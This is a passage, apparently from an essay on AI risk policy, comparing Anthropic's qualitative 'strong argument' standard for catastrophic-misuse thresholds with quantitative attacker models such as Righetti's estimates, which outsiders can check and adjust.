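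Anthropic's policy mostly avoids such numbers. The company says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks developers for a "strong argument" that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment. This approach avoids false precision but makes it hard for outsiders to check what a developer assumed about attackers. Someone who thinks Righetti's rate for PhDs is ten times too low can change it and find that Y now looks better than X. A critic can't do that if a company argues only in words that its safeguards are strong enough and doesn't say who it expects to attack.
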